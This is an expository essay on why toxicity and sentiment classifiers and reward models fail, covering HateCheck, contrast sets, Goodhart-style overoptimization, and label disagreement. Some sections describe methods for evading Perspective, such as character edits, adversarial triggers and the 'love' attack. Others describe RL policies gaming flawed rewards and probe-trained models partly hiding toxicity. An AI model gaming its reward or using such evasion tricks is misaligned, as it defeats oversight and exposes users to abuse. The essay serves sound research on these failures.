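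Some results don't fit a simple list of bad words. All four systems let harmless swearing through, and Perspective and the BERT models still caught most of the hate that contained swear words. Röttger and colleagues conclude that these three models can distinguish some uses of a swear word. But the hateful examples name a protected group, while harmless ones such as "Fucking hell, what a day" don't, so a model could pass both tests by looking for a group's name near hostile words. That would also explain why the same models fail on negated hate, which contains both.

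The BERT model trained on the smaller set seems to have had an even cruder rule. It flagged about four in five neutral statements that mentioned a group, but it was right on only 34.9% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. The second BERT model had the same design but was trained on different tweets. It did much better on neutral statements, which suggests that a good part of the weakness came from the data.

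Perspective was about 80% accurate for all seven groups. The 2017 probes suggested its performance would vary more between groups, but they measured toxicity rather than identity attacks, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

The suite's contrasts are deliberately difficult, so its error rates don't predict how often a moderator would see such mistakes on a real forum. No one selected the sentences for their extreme classifier scores, either. The 3.8% shows that Perspective often responded to the wrong features of a sentence, but not how much hostile text a determined search could get past it, or how harmless a text could be and still get the highest score. Passing a test shows even less, because a model that handles these 133 negated sentences may fail on others.

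### Reversing a film review

Sentiment scorers had the same trouble with negation. HateCheck's structure comes from CheckList, a general method for writing functional tests that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. They used it to test commercial sentiment scorers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On sentences like "The food is not poor", which should count as positive or neutral, the three scorers failed 18.8%, 54.2% and 29.4% of the time, respectively. When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", they failed 90% to 100% of the time.

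A BERT model trained on film reviews failed 84.8% of the sentences with the negation at the end. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, failed only 7.2%. Both models had correctly classified more than 91% of the sentences with negation in their ordinary test set, so that accuracy was a poor guide to how well they handled negation. RoBERTa still failed more than half of cases like "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No."

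Short invented sentences may be an unfair test of a model trained on whole reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, avoided this problem by having crowd workers edit real IMDb film reviews. The workers had to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. In one review of a sports film, "worst ever" became "wildest ever", and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8.

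The researchers trained several models on 1,707 original reviews and tested them on 488 others, before and after editing. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Edited reviews, after training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (weighs words, ignores order) | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% | 91.2% |
| Bi-LSTM (a small network that reads words in sequence) | 79.3% | 55.7% | 92.0% |
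| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 95.1% |

The word-count models fell to chance accuracy because much of what they had learned came from parts of the review that the workers left unchanged. "Romantic" counted as evidence of a positive review and "horror" as evidence of a negative one because romances got better reviews than horror films in the training data. A support vector machine trained on reviews with the edited passages deleted still reached 57.8% accuracy on intact originals, even though the remaining text was compatible with either verdict.

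The Bi-LSTM fell by 24 points even though it could read words in order, so being able to use context wasn't enough. BERT lost only 5 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining had exposed it to much more text, where the accidental patterns in these reviews didn't hold. This supports the critics who say that pretraining matters. But the BERT models in HateCheck had the same pretraining and failed badly on negated hate. Pretraining seems to have helped more with the reviews, where the labelled data was evenly split between good and bad, than with the tweets, where about one in twenty was hateful. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure that this difference in balance was the reason.

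Training on both original and edited reviews largely fixed the problem, whereas doubling the number of originals raised the support vector machine's score on edited reviews only from 51.0% to 54.3%. Part of the improvement may come from another shortcut. The edited reviews seem to be easier to classify, perhaps because the workers often added blunt words such as "great" and "bad", and a model trained on them can learn the editors' habits. Those habits alone shouldn't help on other kinds of text, but compared with training on the same number of originals, training on both raised naive Bayes from 66.9% to 82.6% on Amazon product reviews, and BERT from 80.0% to 85.1%.

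The repair also depended on the proportion of edited reviews in the training data. When the researchers trained the models on the 1,707 edited reviews plus 19,000 originals, naive Bayes fell back to 48.4% on edited reviews, while BERT reached 93.9%.

Experts can make subtler edits than crowd workers. In Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, language researchers made small edits that reversed the meaning of test examples from ten datasets, including 488 IMDb reviews. One review originally said that a film's "gags are copious" but that it "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the gags are "hilarious" and the film creates "a deep connection".

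BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, which made its error rate about two and a half times as high. It got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on their edited versions, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder or more ambiguous. The drop was larger on eight of the other nine datasets. On a reading task that required arithmetic, the model's score fell by more than 25 points.

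Gardner and colleagues distinguish these contrast sets from adversarial examples. A contrast edit changes the correct answer to test whether the model's output changes with it, whereas an adversarial edit keeps the correct answer the same and is meant to change the output. The researchers wrote their edits without consulting a model, so that the results wouldn't reflect one model's quirks. BERT's 15.8% error rate is therefore an estimate of how often it misclassifies a slightly altered review that wasn't designed to fool it.

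## What happens when text is chosen for its score?

HateCheck and the contrast sets were not written to find extreme scores. When someone instead generates many texts and keeps the one with the best score, they favour texts the scorer overrates as well as texts that deserve their scores. Whether the chosen text is any good depends on the kinds of errors the scorer makes.

### A model of selection

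Suppose a text's score is the sum of its true quality and an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If someone draws 100 texts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of a high score comes from quality. The chosen text therefore has an average true quality of about 1.8. That is lower than its score, and lower than the 2.5 that a perfect scorer would have found, but far better than the average of 0 for a random text.

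Now suppose the scorer overrates one text in 1,000 by an extra 10 points. The true quality of these texts averages −3, so they score about 7. A sample of 100 contains at least one of them about 10% of the time (1 − 0.999^100), and a sample of 10,000 almost always does. When one is present, it nearly always has the top score, because the best of 10,000 ordinary texts scores only about 5.4.

| Texts to choose from | Best score, ordinary errors only | True quality of that text | Chance of at least one badly overrated text | True quality of the chosen text once such texts exist |
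|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | −0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | −1.9 |

More searching always helps when the errors are ordinary, but with the rare large errors it helps at first and then lowers quality. This is overoptimization, pushing a proxy so far that its score rises while the true quality falls. An ordinary test would barely show the flaw, because the overrated texts lower the correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.68.

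The damage also depends on how bad the overrated texts are. If their quality averaged 0 instead of −3, the highest-scoring of 10,000 texts would still have a quality of about 1.1, well short of 2.7 but better than a random text.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It considers how the average quality of texts scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution, the average quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values stay fairly common, and quality is not, the average falls back to that of unselected texts. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a very large error than from high quality.

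Ordinary noise is safe only if it is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that in real reward models it is not. They describe a scorer that is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling texts. The highest scores then go to middling texts, because a large error on a middling text is more likely than exceptional quality.

### Selecting for low toxicity

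Selection worked fairly well in the most thorough test with real toxicity classifiers. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, took a DeepMind language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on about 365 million web documents, and tried three ways to make its output less toxic:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
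- **Choosing among samples.** The model wrote up to four continuations of a text, and a separate BERT classifier scored them. The team kept the first one below 0.01, or the lowest of the four if none qualified.
- **Steering.** A small classifier read the language model's internal activity during writing. The method used its output to push the text towards lower predicted toxicity without straying far from the model's original predictions.

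The table shows how often, on Gehman and colleagues' test, Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations of an opening above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Choosing among samples | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Training filter and choosing among samples | 0.08 | 0.01 |
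| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

One classifier chose the samples and another scored them, so the fall from 0.87 to 0.31 can't come only from one classifier's quirks. The training filter lacks this safeguard, because Perspective both removed the documents and scored the results.

Human ratings are better evidence. At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per method, and their average toxicity rating mostly fell along with the average Perspective score. A smaller comparison used tweets as openings and a rating scale from 0 to 1. The strictest training filter cut average rated toxicity from 0.11 to 0.02 after tweets in African-American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 after tweets in what the researchers call White Aligned English, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04. Raters also found the filtered models' text about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

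So using a flawed classifier to select text still improved the text in people's judgement. But choosing among four samples is a very weak search. If one text in 1,000 were abusive but had a low toxicity score, four samples would include such a text only about 0.4% of the time.

### Disputed scores and lost coverage

After strong filtering, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Perspective gave 0.90 to tasting notes for a beer and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons. The correlation between human and Perspective ratings was 0.49 for the original model and 0.17 after the team filtered the training data and chose among samples. It returned to 0.49 when the team added steering, so adding interventions did not always lower the correlation.

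False alarms make up a larger share of high scores whenever real toxicity becomes rarer, so a rise in that share doesn't by itself show that the classifier is breaking under optimization pressure. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of the texts are toxic, 19% of its flags are false. If filtering cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, 71% of its flags are false, even though its error rates on toxic and harmless texts haven't changed.

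The direction of the search also matters. Welbl and colleagues selected for low scores, so a harmless text with a high score was only discarded. The errors that could have undermined their method were toxic texts with low scores, and the human ratings suggest that such texts did not come to dominate the selection.

Discarding harmless text also does harm, much of it to minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring ones. The share with "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. As a rough check on the flags, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. These results fit earlier tests, which found that classifiers use certain words as shortcuts.

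Dialect had a similar effect. Perspective scored 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English above 0.5, and 15.4% of those in White Aligned English. Even after the training data was strictly filtered, Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 22% of the African-American English tweets and 14% of the others. Human raters, however, saw similar levels of toxicity for both dialects.

The training filter also made the model worse at predicting text, as measured by its loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. On ordinary web text, the loss rose from 2.37 to 2.66. A model less than a third of the size, trained on unfiltered text, had a loss of 2.62.

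The increase was uneven. The original model had predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among four ethnic groups, the original model had done best on text about Hispanic Americans, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but loss then rose most on the text about Hispanic Americans. Loss also rose more for African-American English than for White Aligned English, which the original model already predicted better.

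Loss can fail to show this kind of damage. Suppose a filter on the model's output blocked all but one in 100 million texts about women. Welbl and colleagues prove that such a filter can raise the loss by at most 0.18 for a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The system could almost stop writing about women while its loss barely changed, so developers who check a toxicity filter only by its effect on loss are relying on a second seriously flawed proxy.

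### Training on a classifier's choices

Developers can train a language model to produce text that a classifier scores as less toxic, instead of filtering each output. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this with Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model that had not had any safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A scorer picked the least and most toxic reply to each comment, and the researchers trained the model to make the least toxic reply more likely relative to the most toxic one.

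They compared a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, which reads the finished text, with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to predict whether the reply is toxic. Probes interest safety researchers because they might detect things that don't show in the text, such as deception. But training against a probe might teach the model to hide what the probe looks for.

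| Scorer used in training | Toxic replies afterwards | AUC of probes kept out of training | AUC of probes trained afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. All three versions of the training reduced that share, and the probes could still distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones afterwards. Probes worked better on the models trained with probes than on the one trained with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model needs to keep the features a probe uses to learn which replies the probe scores better.

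This is only mild evidence that a toxicity score can stay reliable when used in training. The RoBERTa classifier that judged the final replies had also labeled the probes' training data, and no person checked whether the replies were actually less toxic. The evaluation used one training run and 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. All the candidate replies came from the original model, so the model had little chance to discover an exploit during training and build on it.

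A second experiment applied more direct pressure. The model was trained on toxic comments with a penalty that rose with the probe's toxicity estimate, so each training step could change the internal activity that the probe was reading. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942 after training with the penalty, compared with 0.974 after training without it, but a fresh probe reached 0.973. The penalty seems to have made toxicity slightly harder for the original probe to detect, but not for a new one.

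### Searching for a scorer's mistakes

The methods above were meant to find good text and turned up the scorer's mistakes only as a side effect, but an attacker can search for those mistakes directly. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings of words that would change a model's output when placed in front of almost any text. They used the model's gradients to estimate how changing each word would affect the output, which let them test replacements far more efficiently than by trial and error.

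One of their targets was a small neural network that classified sentences from film reviews with 86.4% accuracy. The team excluded sentiment words from the search, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review might reasonably change its score. Three words chosen to make positive reviews look negative cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another three cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with one word and to 13% with ten.

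A version that used ELMo, an early pretrained language model, was also vulnerable. A single made-up word of four characters reduced its accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive reviews and from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones. The attacks differed, so these results aren't strictly comparable with those for the first model, but this amount of pretraining clearly did not remove the vulnerability.

Some of the errors were shared across networks. On a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Wallace and colleagues built single-word triggers using two models and tried them on a third. When the second sentence did follow from the first, any of the five best triggers cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to about 1% or less. These figures may somewhat overstate the failure, because one trigger was "nobody", which a reader could take as changing the meaning.

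Rejecting text that looks like nonsense would not stop every trigger. Most of the sentiment triggers were nonsense that a person would notice at once, but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a search that found effective triggers that looked natural to people.

These attacks required access to the target's internal workings, which Jigsaw never gave to users of Perspective. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, worked around this by training their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. It performed well by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.965. They searched for character changes that fooled the classifier, then trained another network to imitate the search.

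The experiment also shows that a search needs far fewer edits than random changes do. Random character changes took an average of 56 edits to make the team's classifier stop labeling a comment toxic. The team's most thorough search took 3.2, and the network that imitated it took about 5.

The researchers then used that network to alter 136 toxic sentences, making an average of five character changes in each, and sent the results to Perspective. The mean score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the sentences no longer scored above 0.7, the researchers' cutoff for toxic. In a related check, the changes hardly affected people's judgments. Annotators called 89.8% of the original toxic sentences toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones.

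The 42% includes sentences that Perspective rated uncertain, between 0.3 and 0.7, after the edits, so fewer than 42% were rated harmless. But the attack chose its edits without using Perspective's scores, and a search that used them would probably have done better. The result is more informative than Hosseini and colleagues' nine phrases because the team chose the sentences at random, but it applies only to the version of Perspective that Jigsaw was running at the time.

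### Reinforcement learning on a flawed score

Reinforcement learning can find a scorer's mistakes even when nobody intends to attack the scorer. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), researchers trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews after removing the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. Its average sentiment score rose from 0.49 to 0.84 because it used stock praise such as "worth watching" whatever the context.

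Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, measured how rare labelling errors can be and still determine which text gets chosen. They used Sudoku grids, written as strings of digits, because a program can check whether a grid is valid. They trained a small classifier on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. They deliberately mislabelled 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the total) as valid, and made these the only grids ending in 7.

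The classifier was right on 99.3% of the test grids, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. When they trained a generator to complete partly filled grids, with the classifier's score as its reward, about 85% of its grids soon ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, completed 74.7% of grids correctly.

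Here, real training produced the same collapse as the selection model. Each reward for a final 7 made the generator more likely to produce another, so the collapse didn't depend on a lucky sample. However, the setup favoured failure, because the classifier was tiny and the team set the strength of the drift penalty to get the highest reward.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even a stricter penalty may not be enough for a very capable system. The penalty is large only for behaviour to which the original model gave a low probability. A model that has learned by imitation can't justifiably give a very low probability to simple behaviour in a situation it has never seen, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. Reinforcement learning can therefore exploit the reward through such behaviour while incurring little penalty.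 Their proof concerns an idealized learner, and they say that present systems are too weak to show the failure in full.

Mislabelled examples weren't necessary either. In another experiment, Pang and colleagues labelled every grid correctly, but 99.9% of the invalid ones repeated a digit in the last nine places. The new classifier was 99.9% accurate on similar grids. Early in training, the generator wrote mostly grids without such a repeat, and these earned an average reward of at least 0.98 even though 92.8% were invalid.

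## How much of the failure comes from the labels?

People who discount the failures of toxicity classifiers often blame the labels, because a model that copies its raters' mistakes has learned what they taught it. Separating three gaps between what people value and what a classifier's score measures helps show how much of the failure the labels explain.

### Definition, labelling and learning

The definition gap is the difference between what people value and how toxicity is defined. A courteous post that talks someone out of cancer treatment does more harm than most insults, but it isn't toxic in Jigsaw's sense, so a low score is correct. Hartmann and colleagues also question Jigsaw's assumption that toxic comments drive people away. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on their feeds when toxic posts were removed. If people stay for fights they would be better off without,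 even a perfect forecast of who will leave misses much of the harm.

The labelling gap is the difference between the definition of toxicity and the labels raters produce. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, its instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Raters could therefore label a rude joke toxic even if it would drive nobody away.

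The learning gap is the difference between the labels and what the model learned from them, and only this gap is a failure of learning. A person who reads a misspelled insult still sees an insult, so a classifier that gives it a low score isn't copying human judgment. The high scores that Jigsaw's early models gave to harmless sentences about gay people are also part of this gap, because raters had labelled most of the training comments correctly. Even so, the algorithm may not be the cause, since a shortcut may have fit the training examples as well as the right rule did.

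Researchers can investigate a disputed score by showing the text to new raters with the original instructions. If the new raters agree with the model, the model has learned its labels and the fault lies in the definition or the labelling. Outsiders could seldom do this properly for Perspective, because Jigsaw didn't publish who its raters were. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers could measure Perspective's biases but couldn't trace them to the raters, the instructions or the choice of training text.

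### Changing the model or changing the data

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven published hate speech detectors to compare the effects of models and data. They ranged from logistic regression, which adds up weights for short strings of characters or words, to neural networks that read words in sequence. Six of the seven detectors sorted text into two classes, so the team could test each of these on the others' data.

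They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of hateful texts it catches. They calculated the score for each class and took the average, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Model | Original training data | Score on that data | Scores on the other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters | Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.24 to 0.50 |
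| Small neural network on characters | Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Hateful tweets against all others | 0.70 | 0.11 to 0.51 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Racist or sexist tweets | 0.83 | 0.14 to 0.44 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Hateful tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.50 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | Racist or sexist tweets | 0.78 | 0.23 to 0.47 |

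The first model's score fell from 0.86 on Wikipedia comments to 0.24 on tweets about refugees and Muslims. The tweet dataset has 414 hateful tweets and 2,021 ordinary ones, so a program that called every tweet ordinary would score about 0.45. If the test tweets had the same mix, a score of 0.24 means the model flagged more than half of the ordinary ones as hateful.

The team then retrained the four two-class designs on each dataset in turn, and the differences between them nearly disappeared. They scored from 0.85 to 0.87 on the Wikipedia comments and from 0.78 to 0.83 on the racist or sexist tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that the data matters more than the model and that "the problem stems from the labels themselves", because each dataset used a different definition of hate.

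The swap changed the text as well as the labels. Wikipedia talk pages and tweets differ in length, slang and subject, so distribution shift could have caused much of the fall even if every rater had followed the same rules. One result clearly came from the learning gap. The model trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims correctly classified 89% of offensive tweets as not hateful, compared with 23% to 40% for the other models. It scored well because it had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text, and more than 40% of the words in these tweets were missing from its small vocabulary.

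Gröndahl and colleagues also infer from the similar scores that even the neural networks had learned little more than short word sequences. This fits the evidence that classifiers rely on lexical shortcuts, but models can reach the same score in different ways, and the team's attacks suggest that these models did. When the team added between 10 and 50 common English words to the end of hateful tweets, the LSTM's score on the hateful class fell from 0.70 to 0.27. The score of a network combining convolutional and recurrent layers, trained on the same tweets and labels, fell only from 0.76 to 0.64.

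The attack in the paper's title removes all the spaces from a text and adds the word "love". Models that take whole words as input could then recognize only "love", and their scores fell to 0.01 or less. The two character models fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. On Perspective, the attack lowered the scores of nine insulting sentences from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37. Better labels for the original comments would not have prevented this, because the raters had never indicated that removing the spaces from an insult makes it harmless.

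ULMFiT, an early pretrained model, didn't improve the ordinary scores. It had learned to predict Wikipedia text, and Gröndahl and colleagues trained it further on three of the Twitter datasets. It scored 0.62, 0.75 and 0.80, against 0.66, 0.84 and 0.86 for the best of the older models. They call this trial preliminary. It was also a poor test of whether pretraining brings a model closer to human values, because a model that identified hate more accurately than the raters would lose points wherever its labels differed from theirs.

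### Is a high score for swearing a mistake?

Gröndahl and colleagues also added a common swear word to harmless sentences and sent them to Perspective. The score rose from 0.03 to 0.82 for "You are great", from 0.02 to 0.77 for "I love you", and from 0.02 to 0.68 for "Food is amazing".

All three high scores are wrong as judgements about hate. They may be partly right as forecasts of Jigsaw's labels, since the raters could call a comment toxic for rudeness alone and some people find any swearing rude. But a score of 0.82 should mean that about eight in ten raters would call the sweary compliment toxic. If only three in ten would, most of the score comes from the learning gap, probably because the swear word appeared mainly in abusive training comments. The experiment didn't include human ratings of these sentences, so it can't show how much of the error comes from the labels.

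Whether the raters objected to the compliment matters for the argument about values. If they did, Perspective learned what they wanted, and what they wanted was too crude. A larger model would then only predict their objection better.

### Where the training texts came from

Abuse is rare in ordinary conversation, so a random sample gives a model few examples of it. The Wikipedia dataset contains 13,590 personal attacks and 102,274 ordinary comments, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 88% of the time.

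Researchers who want more examples of abuse often search for them, which creates other problems. One widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets began with a search for phrases from an online list of hate speech. Raters put 77% of the tweets in the "offensive" class and only 6% in the "hate speech" class. The list included usually harmless words such as "bird" and "yankees". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that a simple model trained on the collection therefore learned to treat those words as evidence that a tweet was not hate speech.

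The dataset of racist and sexist tweets had a worse flaw. One user wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two users wrote 70% of the sexist ones. A model could do well on this data by recognizing those users' favourite subjects and phrases, and a test set drawn from the same tweets wouldn't reveal that.

### Dialect

Sap and colleagues give some of the best evidence for separating the gaps, because they examined the labels, the models and the raters. They studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them, and used a word-based model to estimate which tweets were written in it.

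In the collection of 25,000 tweets, the probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label. In a second collection, of 100,000 tweets, the correlation with the "abusive" label was 0.35. These figures don't prove that the raters were biased, since the search for hateful phrases may have picked up different kinds of tweets in different dialects.

The team then trained a small neural network on each collection. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, the first network classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. These are errors by the raters' standard, so biased labels can't fully explain them. The network had strengthened the association between dialect and offence that was in the labels.

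The choice of tweets made this easy. The same network was right on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English, which is possible only if raters had labeled at least 88% of them offensive (1 − 0.057/0.463), so a model that treated the dialect as offensive would have scored well on them. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) likewise warns that a model can learn and amplify a false link between dialect and abuse even when the labels are perfect.

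To test the raters, Sap and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions. The table shows how often raters answered "yes" for the tweets in African American English.

| What the raters saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

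The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the differences show a labelling gap that a little context can narrow. The experiment may overstate the effect of context alone, because raters also read in the instructions that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and some may have followed that hint. About three-quarters of the raters were white, and the fall from 26.9% to 23.2% was not statistically significant.

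*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), who trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found similar bias against African American English in all of them. Raters' beliefs also affect the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to see the dialect as toxic, while the raters' race made no difference.

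Adding raters would reduce random errors. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if most raters misread a dialect in the same way, adding more of them makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

### Researchers who took the score for more than it was

Some apparent failures of Perspective came from people using it to measure things it wasn't built to measure. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 83 tested Perspective as a detector of toxicity or hate speech, and 50 used it to measure online discussion. Many of the benchmarks in the first group had labels for hate speech or offensive language, which aren't the same as toxicity. Some papers in the second group presented toxicity scores as measurements of hate or political incivility without mentioning the difference.

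Gervais and colleagues (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with people's judgements of incivility. The best F1 score at any cutoff was 0.33. A politician can be uncivil without using rude words, so the definition gap may explain much of this failure. Other failures look more like gaps in the training data. For example, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

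Jigsaw's unannounced updates also changed how language models ranked against one another. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023), which reported the 49% drop in texts marked toxic (its own counts give 46%), also rescored old outputs in a benchmark of 37 language models. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its text was the same.

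Retraining also fixed some known weaknesses. When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the edits that had fooled Perspective in early 2017, the altered insults scored between 0.38 and 0.94, up from no more than 0.20 in the original experiment.

Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels for training other classifiers, so Perspective's learning errors became labelling errors in those classifiers' training data. Reward models face a similar risk when developers train them on preference labels produced by language models.

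### Preference labels have the same troubles

The labels behind reward models would have to be much better for the critics' explanation to set toxicity classifiers apart. A common measure of label quality is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between raters for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the dialect experiment, pairs of raters agreed 76% of the time about whether a tweet could offend anyone, and κ was 0.48. They agreed 74% of the time about whether it offended them personally, but κ was 0.30, because most answers were "no", so chance alone would produce more agreement.

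Preference labels start out no better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people compared or rated the same pairs of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, the figure was 24%. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that reviewers later checked every rating at least twice, which raised agreement considerably. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a κ of 0.89 for a newer dataset.

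| Labels | κ | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet could offend anyone (Sap and colleagues) | 0.48 | Kept |
| Tweet offends the rater (Sap and colleagues) | 0.30 | Kept |
| MultiPref preferences (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.27 | Kept |
| HelpSteer2 preferences (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.39 | Kept |
| Helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* | 0.47, then 0.71 | Reviewers checked the ratings |
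| Preferences in HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) | 0.89 | Kept the three closest ratings and dropped the most disputed pairs |

The comparison is rough, because the preference studies used a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. The 0.89 is also partly a result of how the team cleaned the data, which was to keep the three closest ratings. If five people chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so this method would produce perfect agreement from random answers. The real raters used a six-point scale, which weakens this effect, and many had relevant degrees or work experience. Reward models trained on the data also beat earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two benchmarks, so the labels carried useful information. But the κ was measured after cleaning, so it is little evidence of how often people agree.

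Other recent figures suggest that disagreement is still common. In *SocialArena* (2026), all three raters agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% expected by chance. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), an automatic tool for finding suspicious labels flagged 39% of one popular preference dataset but under 4% of another. Such a tool flags labels that are hard to predict, which may reflect honest differences of taste rather than errors.

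Taste seems to explain much of the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues read a sample of disputed pairs, differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. A single score can't match the preferences of both someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a long one. Some of the disagreement is therefore a definition gap, because developers want to measure which answer is better, and for many questions people don't agree on what makes an answer better.

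People also sometimes give different answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability p, independently each time. Then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8. A reward model that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would match only 80% of such labels. The sample is tiny, so this is a rough estimate.

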